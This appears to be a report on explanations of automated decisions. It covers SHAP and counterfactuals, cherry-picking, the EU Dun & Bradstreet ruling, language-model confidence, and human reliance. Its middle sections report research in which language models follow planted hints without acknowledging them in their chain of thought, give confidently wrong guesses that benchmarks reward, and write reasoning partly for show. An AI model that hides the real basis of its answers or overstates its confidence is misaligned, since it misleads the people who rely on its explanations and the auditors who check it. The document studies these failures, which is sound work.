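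Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative in the sense above if it has no such region of stability around either the suggested file or the applicant's own, and informative if it has one. This comes closest to an explanation with a proof. How hard it is to provide depends on the model. The German example uses a single decision tree, so the provider can read the region from the tree's conditions. For a large forest or a neural network, someone has to prove that the region contains no exceptions, or test many points and accept that an exception could remain. A card also describes only the current model. If the bank refits its model next year, the applicant can't rely on the card unless the bank has promised to honour it.

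The paper also has a SHAP card for doctors. Its example is a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for the predicted risk of heart disease. A doctor who sees higher values for older patients may conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. For another patient in the paper, the predicted risk falls with age because the SHAP values of other inputs change too. The card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients alongside the range of changes in the model's output when their ages vary. If that range is wide, the doctor should ignore the plot. The researchers admit that SHAP cards are more technical than those for counterfactuals, and they haven't yet tested whether either kind prevents misunderstandings.

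### Choosing which explanation to give

One decision often has many correct explanations, although this section has so far assumed a single explanation and an honest provider. In the small credit model, SHAP ranks late payments first, while the counterfactual includes only income. SHAP's results also depend on the reference group. If that group consists only of borrowers who have paid late, the average score is 25%, and SHAP assigns 6 points to income and 0 to late payments. The model and the applicant haven't changed, and removing her late payments would still cut her score from 31% to 9%.

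A provider can exploit its freedom to choose among explanations. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had declared a preference for explanations with the fewest changes, so he should have given her the one about gender. The paper calls an explanation cherry-picked when it isn't the best available by the provider's own criterion.

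Bob can also hide the choice by picking the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, the model would accept a woman if she earned €3,000 more and were a man. It would also accept her if she earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and were a year older. If the rule is to change as few inputs as possible, the counterfactual that mentions gender is chosen, because it changes two inputs instead of three. If the rule is to put all the inputs on a common scale and choose the smallest distance, the other is chosen, because its distance is 1.025 instead of 1.044. Both rules are standard, so an auditor who sees only the chosen counterfactual has no reason to object.

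Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because methods used honestly already produce such varied counterfactuals that a cherry-picked one doesn't stand out on the usual quality measures. They recommend making explanations reproducible and fixing the procedure in advance. A dated record of the ranking rule would be only a process guarantee, but it would stop Bob from changing the rule after seeing the results. If gender is an input, an auditor who can run the model can also change Alice's gender and see whether the output changes, as with the name swaps described earlier.

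A provider can also deliberately build an unfair model that looks fair. To compute SHAP values, the software mixes one person's details with another's, so it often runs the model on combinations that no real applicant would have. A model can use race or sex to judge real applicants but ignore them in these artificial cases, and the explanation will then suggest that they played no part. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review more than 300 publications and conclude that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. They also note that a bias test on outcomes can miss the same problem. A lender might approve two applicants who differ only in their group, while its model counts debt more heavily against one of them.

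### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) repeats the main reason, which is that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. A readable model needs no such approximation because it serves as its own explanation.

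The credit model above can be turned into a scorecard that starts at 3%, adds 8 points for a lower income and adds 18 for late payments. The applicant now scores 29% instead of 31%. She can work out that a higher income would only bring her down to 21%, which is still too high, and that a clean record would bring her to 11%. SHAP also becomes trustworthy because the scorecard is *additive*, meaning that each input contributes the same amount whatever the others are. The SHAP values for a higher and a lower income differ by exactly 8 points, which is the real effect of the change.

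The scorecard may be less accurate than the original model. All four of its scores differ from the original ones by 2 percentage points, and the lender now refuses a borrower with a higher income and late payments, whose score rises from 19% to 21%. If the original scores were more accurate, that borrower loses a loan so that the applicant can have a clearer explanation. This possible loss of accuracy is the main argument for post-hoc methods, which work with any model. The size of the loss depends on the data, and the lender can measure it by testing both models on the same past loans. When the loss is small, the scorecard is the better choice for a decision that people are entitled to contest.

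A readable model can still be wrong. A scorecard can rest on badly cleaned data or penalise people for where they live, although the penalty is at least visible. A decision tree with thousands of questions isn't readable in practice. For some tasks, no simple substitute exists. Leonelli accepts that a decision tree can't replace a large language model, and proposes limiting the language model to extracting facts from documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts have approved, would then do the reasoning. Someone who disagreed with a benefits decision, for example, could point to the exact step that was wrong. This is still only a proposed design, and Leonelli says the hardest part, reliably translating ordinary language into the network's variables, is unsolved.

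Readable models and proven regions of stability may be more closely related than they appear. Günther and colleagues, in their work on informativeness, conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is simple. An explanation card requires the model to be simple only in the neighbourhood of the person who gets the card. A bank could therefore keep a complicated model and give reliable advice to some applicants, but it would have to tell the others that it had no reliable advice for them.

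### What the Court of Justice requires

The leading EU case on what counts as an explanation of a credit score is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, the opposite of the assessment the phone company had relied on.

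The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that they can understand which of their data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company must meet this duty even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

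A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data can't simply withhold it. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with this requirement.

SHAP fits the judgment poorly. A list of attributions is short and names the data, but it doesn't show how different data would have changed the result, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a reader can't reliably work this out from the numbers. A counterfactual is much closer to the Court's suggestion, but it covers only one variation, and the provider may have picked that variation to hide something. A card that states the range over which the advice holds, or a graph of the score at different incomes, fits the Court's phrase "the extent to which a variation"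 better than attributions or a single counterfactual. The Court didn't prescribe a method, so national courts will have to decide whether one counterfactual is enough.

An explanation that helps someone plan may be of little use for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish *recourse*, which aims at a better decision next time, from contesting a decision already made. Suppose a bank mistakenly recorded the $4,000 balance as $400. "Raise your balance to $14,000" would still be a true counterfactual, but it would give the applicant no hint of the error, whereas a copy of her file would show the wrong balance. The Court treats access to that data as a separate right, so a careful applicant should ask for her file as well as an explanation. Huang and Grote also suggest letting people test a limited number of their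 own counterfactuals on the model. This would make cherry-picking harder, because the applicant would choose the questions instead of the lender. Alice, for example, could have asked what would have happened if she were a man.

The judgment covers only decisions made solely by automated means. If a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, our applicant would probably have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which has weaker enforcement. In either case, the accuracy of an explanation depends on the provider's honesty unless someone can compare it with the model. The Austrian customer knew something was wrong because the score she received contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that matched the refusal would have given her no such clue, and only an authority or court with access to the system could have exposed it.

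### What the international specification offers

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), offers guidance for providers. It classifies explanation methods by audience, form and technical approach, and includes both post-hoc methods and models that people can read directly. It covers explanations at every stage from the first idea for a system to its retirement, including how to evaluate them. Its list of stakeholders includes the "AI subject", called the affected person in this report. An annex covers concerns and limitations, which in the March 2025 draft included over-interpretation, misinterpretation and excessive persuasion.

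The document's introduction presents these methods as ways for organisations to comply with regulation. But its scope is limited to describing the methods and giving guidance on when they apply, and it sets no minimum level of faithfulness. It can help a provider notice that a loan applicant and a software engineer need different explanations. A provider that chose SHAP for the applicant would still have to run the model to find out whether saving more money would lower her score.

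## Confidence and reasons stated by language models

A lender could also have a language model read the applicant's file and write her a letter that says, "I am 90% sure you would default. I decided this because of your late payments." SHAP and counterfactual software calculate their results from a model by a fixed procedure, but a language model produces both sentences in this letter the way it produces all its text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word). The 90% or the reason may be accurate, but neither is a direct measurement of what happened inside the model.

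*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research in which a model computed a confidence signal while generating its answer and later used it to state its confidence as a number. But other researchers found that the signal for whether an answer is right and the signal for the confidence the model will state point in unrelated directions inside the network. A model can therefore contain information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

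### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The first way to measure a language model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.8 on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.8. For a longer answer, software can multiply the probabilities, so three tokens with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Multiplying penalises long answers and splits the probability of one fact among its possible wordings. A variant called P(True) avoids both problems. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "True". Both methods require access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold for their leading models.

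Anyone can simply ask the model how sure it is, but the printed number hides some of the information. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stops the model after it has written "0." and reads the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d. The confidence is then

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the first digit of a model's stated confidence has a 0.6 probability of being 9 and a 0.4 probability of being 5, the user will usually see a percentage in the nineties, but the average is 79%.

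The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Checking for agreement would have exposed this guessing, but it cannot expose a mistake that the model repeats every time.

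### How well calibrated the figures are

Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking of token probabilities and stated confidence can change with how researchers measure it, even for the same answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using the older model gpt-4.1-mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure for only three. Those figures averaged 92%, although the model got nearly all the problems wrong.

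ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence in 15 leading commercial models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. The researchers used the Brier score, which averages (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is perfect. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% gets 0.1875, while someone who always claims certainty and is wrong 37% of the time gets 0.37.

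Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation. The models' developers have since released newer ones, which may do better, but Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models in the test.

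Calibration scores also depend on accuracy. Suppose two models state 100% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their calibration errors are 10 and 40 points, yet neither model's confidence shows which answers are wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, controlled for accuracy, for example by comparing open models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Many apparent advantages of larger models shrank, and the ranking often reversed. Users benefit when a model makes fewer mistakes, but a good calibration score doesn't show that the model's confidence will be lower when it is wrong.

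Training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use can also make it overconfident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four families of open models before and after developers trained them to produce preferred answers. The probability the models assigned to their chosen option rose by about 9 points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. Further training can reduce the problem. A method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cut the calibration error of a confidence estimate based on agreement from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

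A current model's stated confidence of 90% can be a useful estimate if someone has checked such figures against how often the model was correct on similar questions. Even then, the guarantee applies to the answers as a group, not to any single answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain confident errors by the way developers train and test models. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. The paper compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, and proves that

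error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the model's own probabilities would misclassify statements in an even mix of true and false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after this stage. Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the data reveals a date that the model hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

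Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but the usual tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 questions out of 100 and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected score is 70 if it guesses on the others and 60 if it answers "I don't know". A developer who picks the version with the higher score will therefore favor the one that guesses.

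The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. The guessing model would then expect 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 points, and the honest one would still get 60.

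The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. To measure that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under both kinds of scoring.

### Attempts to change the incentive

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the question, using 4,326 short factual questions on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard position would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for errors. The models also abstained more as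 the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

Moon found that smaller open models respond to the wording of the rule but hardly to the threshold. The main test covered 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training). At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, they barely followed the threshold. A chatbot that often admits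 ignorance may therefore have learned to react to a phrase in its instructions.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering despite penalties for wrong answers, even when told to act on their own confidence. Training has had mixed results. Moon trained a model to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold of 50% or 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. It should have answered more questions at 30% than at 50%, but it answered 17% at 30% and 31% at 50%. At 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes similar difficulties in earlier attempts to train one model for every threshold.

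A developer can instead use software outside the model to decide when to abstain. In another of Moon's tests, software recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers and returned only the answers that scored above a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this clearly beat relying on the model to abstain. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, at a threshold of 75%, the software did worse than never answering. Conformal prediction has the same weakness under distribution shift.

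Some public leaderboards now count wrong answers against a model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a knowledge test that penalises errors but not refusals. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model with 50 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 10 refusals has a rate of 80%. Accuracy and hallucination rate can favour different models. In figures from April 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

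### Stated reasons and the hint test

A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, usually in a separate text before the reply. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, but the steps may misdescribe how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the network combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with other addition features. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

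Few researchers can inspect a network this closely, so most use a hint test:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last step. In a loan decision, the hint might be an officer's note that the applicant "looks risky". A model could follow the note and then give the applicant's income as its only reason for refusing the loan.

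In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported faithfulness rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These are the best-known figures, but both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

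DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the judge (another language model, Claude Sonnet 4) accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Scores also depended on the judging method. Across all 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4 put faithfulness at 69.7%, while a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models, put it at 82.6%. No human labelled the cases to check which figure was more accurate.

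| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentioned the professor but then claimed to reach the same answer independently could therefore fail Claude's check.

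A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. When a model followed the hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times without one of the words appearing in an answer. These figures are rough because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which may appear in a long text by chance. The prompts also asked only for a choice among the options, so some answers may have omitted the hint because they gave hardly any reasons.

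### Whether the hint test is too harsh

Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This caution is well founded because every short explanation leaves things out, but what it includes can still be true. A model that gives two answers similar probability may also switch between them by chance, in which case it is correct not to mention the hint.

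Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought needn't report every internal step, but they require it to include the factors that decided the answer. This is a reasonable standard for the refused applicant. Leaving out some arithmetic does her no harm, but if the explanation omits the officer's note, she will dispute the wrong thing. They also found that about 22% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a true account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

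A model's stated reasoning can be informative but incomplete. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They compared these predictions with what another language model could infer from the text written so far. On fairly easy questions, the classifiers could often identify the answer near the start, well before it could be inferred from the text, so much of the later reasoning was for show. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's text and from its internal activity at almost the same pace. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar but weaker contrast between the two kinds of question. In both models, passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the classifiers' predictions also shifted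 a lot.

An auditor should therefore read the chain of thought if the provider makes it available, especially for hard cases. If the chain of thought mentions the officer's note, the auditor has something to investigate. If it doesn't, the auditor can rerun the file without the note, as in the name swaps described earlier.

### A true reason that doesn't help

The hint test concerns decisions that the language model makes itself. Often, a separate set of rules makes the decision and the model only explains it. Faithfulness is then easier to check because the rules are written down, but an explanation that passes that check can still mislead the person who relies on it.

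*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B was given both the rules and the application. Its explanation included the excess assets and the correct regulation, but not the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

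Arunkumar calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, without changing what the person asked for. Suppose R₁, R₂ and so on are the separate reasons for a refusal, each a minimal set of facts that is enough on its own, and C is the set of facts that the explanation cites. The explanation is valid if and only if

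C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every reason Rᵢ

If C contains no fact from one of the reasons, that reason is still sufficient for a refusal, whatever the person does about the others. For the family, R₁ is the assets and R₂ is the home, so an explanation has to cite both. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason.

The study covered seven rule systems. Three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, changing the facts behind only one was almost never enough to reverse it. The exception was a set of access rules in which all the reasons involved the same fact, the user's role. Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations for 420 refusals, and software used the rules to check whether changing the cited facts could reverse each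 refusal.

Arunkumar also tested whether the usual correctness checks would identify the unhelpful explanations. For refusals with only one reason, checking that the explanation named a true reason separated valid from invalid explanations with an AUC of 0.93 for the smaller open models. For refusals with several reasons, the AUC across all 20 models was 0.49, no better than chance. An explanation that names only the assets is as true as one that names both the assets and the home, so checking for truth can't distinguish them.

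Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty when asked whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings, and their AUC was at most 0.62. When Arunkumar asked them whether acting on the explanation would work, the AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An agency that wants to use such a judge first needs to check its ratings against the actual rules.

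Newer and larger models did much better. For refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave valid explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. Letting four open models reason before they answered raised their rates of valid explanations from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But the frontier models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, so applicants refused for the most reasons would get the least reliable explanations.

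### Building explanations from the rules

Arunkumar asked three small models to say what people would need to change, which made almost no difference. Asking models to list every rule behind the refusal worked better, and improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. However, the explanations became longer and more often included facts that had not contributed to the refusal.

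The most dependable method was to have software work out all the reasons from the rules and use the language model only to word them. Given the full list of reasons, the three small models produced valid explanations 95% of the time on average. Even a strong model, Gemma-4-31B, did badly when it had to explain a decision without seeing the rules. Its share of valid explanations fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% for public housing.

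Even these figures overstate how useful the explanations are as practical advice, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the cited facts would lead to an approval, even if it doesn't name that change. When the three small models had to say what to change, and software applied exactly those changes, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval. When the prompt supplied the smallest sufficient change, the figure was still only 30% to 69%. An agency should therefore test the advice in the finished letter against the rules before sending it. If the changed application passes, the applicant has a case guarantee, which lasts as long as the rules and the rest of the file stay the same.

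A lender can do the same with fixed rules, such as a minimum income or a maximum debt, and check the changed file against its credit model as it would any other counterfactual.

The study has some limits. Another language model extracted the facts cited in the explanations, although its verdicts matched a human's on 95% of a sample of 200. The rule systems were simplified, and software had generated the applicants as combinations of facts, so the results don't show how often real agencies give bad advice.

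Some people who are refused a benefit can't reasonably do anything to qualify, so no explanation could show them how. In the three benefit systems, facts that applicants can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, were enough on their own to cause between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons, counting every possible combination of facts equally. An honest letter would tell these applicants that no change they could make would help. Arunkumar did not measure how often the models tell applicants this.

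## How non-expert users respond to explanations and uncertainty

Even a faithful explanation or a well-calibrated score improves a decision only if the reader acts on it sensibly. A loan officer who makes the final choice after seeing a model's recommendation should follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. Their experiments mostly put participants in the officer's position, not the applicant's, and few participants have any training in the task.

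### Measuring appropriate reliance

Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) | Corrective override |

Suppose there are two possible answers and the advice is right in a share a of cases. If people follow right advice at a rate x and override wrong advice at a rate y, then

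accuracy = a × x + (1 − a) × y

If a model is right 75% of the time and an officer follows 60% of its recommendations at random, without reading the applications, the officer's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55%. If a more persuasive screen gets the officer to follow 90% of them, still without reading, accuracy rises to 70%. Accuracy can therefore rise either because people judge the advice better or because they simply follow it more often. The gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice separates the two. It is zero for this officer at both rates, and 100 points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice.

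Researchers have not settled on a single measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively and found three competing definitions. In most of the studies, participants answered alone first, then saw the AI's advice and decided whether to change their answer. This design shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. When participants see the advice from the start, researchers can't distinguish those who followed it from those who would have agreed anyway. Asking participants how much they trust a system can't replace these measures, because people sometimes follow advice they distrust.

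### The used-car experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a preregistered experiment that separates the four outcomes. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and excluded professional dealers. Each participant saw the photographs, specifications and asking price of 16 cars and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. The language model GPT-5.1 gave a recommendation on every car, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of its recommendations were right. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation.

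| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, because participants followed right advice more often. Participants didn't catch more of the model's mistakes. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from 9.9 to 12.3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Since only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, the experiment could have missed a modest increase or decrease in how often participants overrode them.

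Participants overrode the model in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice, so participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group.

The experiment also tested a second kind of transparency by showing half of the participants two further verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them made participants more likely to follow right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made no difference to what participants did. Agreement was no sign of accuracy, because the researchers had made the model equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model,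 which could make the same mistake twice. A lender could create the same false reassurance by showing its officers two scores from models trained on the same loans.

### What many experiments show together

To combine experiments with different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average results by the standard deviation (the spread among individuals). In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation in accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be a little over one percentage point.

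Early experiments disagreed about whether explanations add anything to a prediction alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 11 comparisons with 999 observations and found no significant benefit. The difference was 0.07 in favour of explanations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which includes both a useful benefit and some harm. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a difference of 0.09 across 7,706 participants, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, such as those that excluded many participants after the fact, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most careful studies. The benefit did not differ clearly between feature attributions, counterfactuals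 and examples.

Explanations therefore seem to help a little on average, and possibly not at all. In both analyses, people with a prediction and an explanation did much better than people with no help, by 0.59 and 0.52, so nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. Both analyses pooled accuracy, so the small extra benefit from explanations may come from people following the model more often.

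In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size 0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant difference. The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone correctly identified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help only 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, and people with help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to override the AI's advice.

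For *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The explanations may not have caused the larger gains, because the experiments also differed in other ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Explanations could also have increased the gains simply by making people defer more to a model that was better than they were.

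### When checking is easier than trusting

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, a participant who has to read a passage to answer a question saves little effort by reading a paragraph explaining the AI's answer instead, and may accept the answer without checking it.

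In the main experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so tracing it revealed the mistake. The highlighting didn't reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, where tracing the route was much quicker than solving the maze alone.

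Further experiments supported this account. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of a written list of turns, and when a correct answer earned them more money. Overreliance is thus partly a choice that designers and employers can influence. For example, a loan officer who has three minutes per file and faces no penalty for accepting the model's recommendation has little reason to check it.

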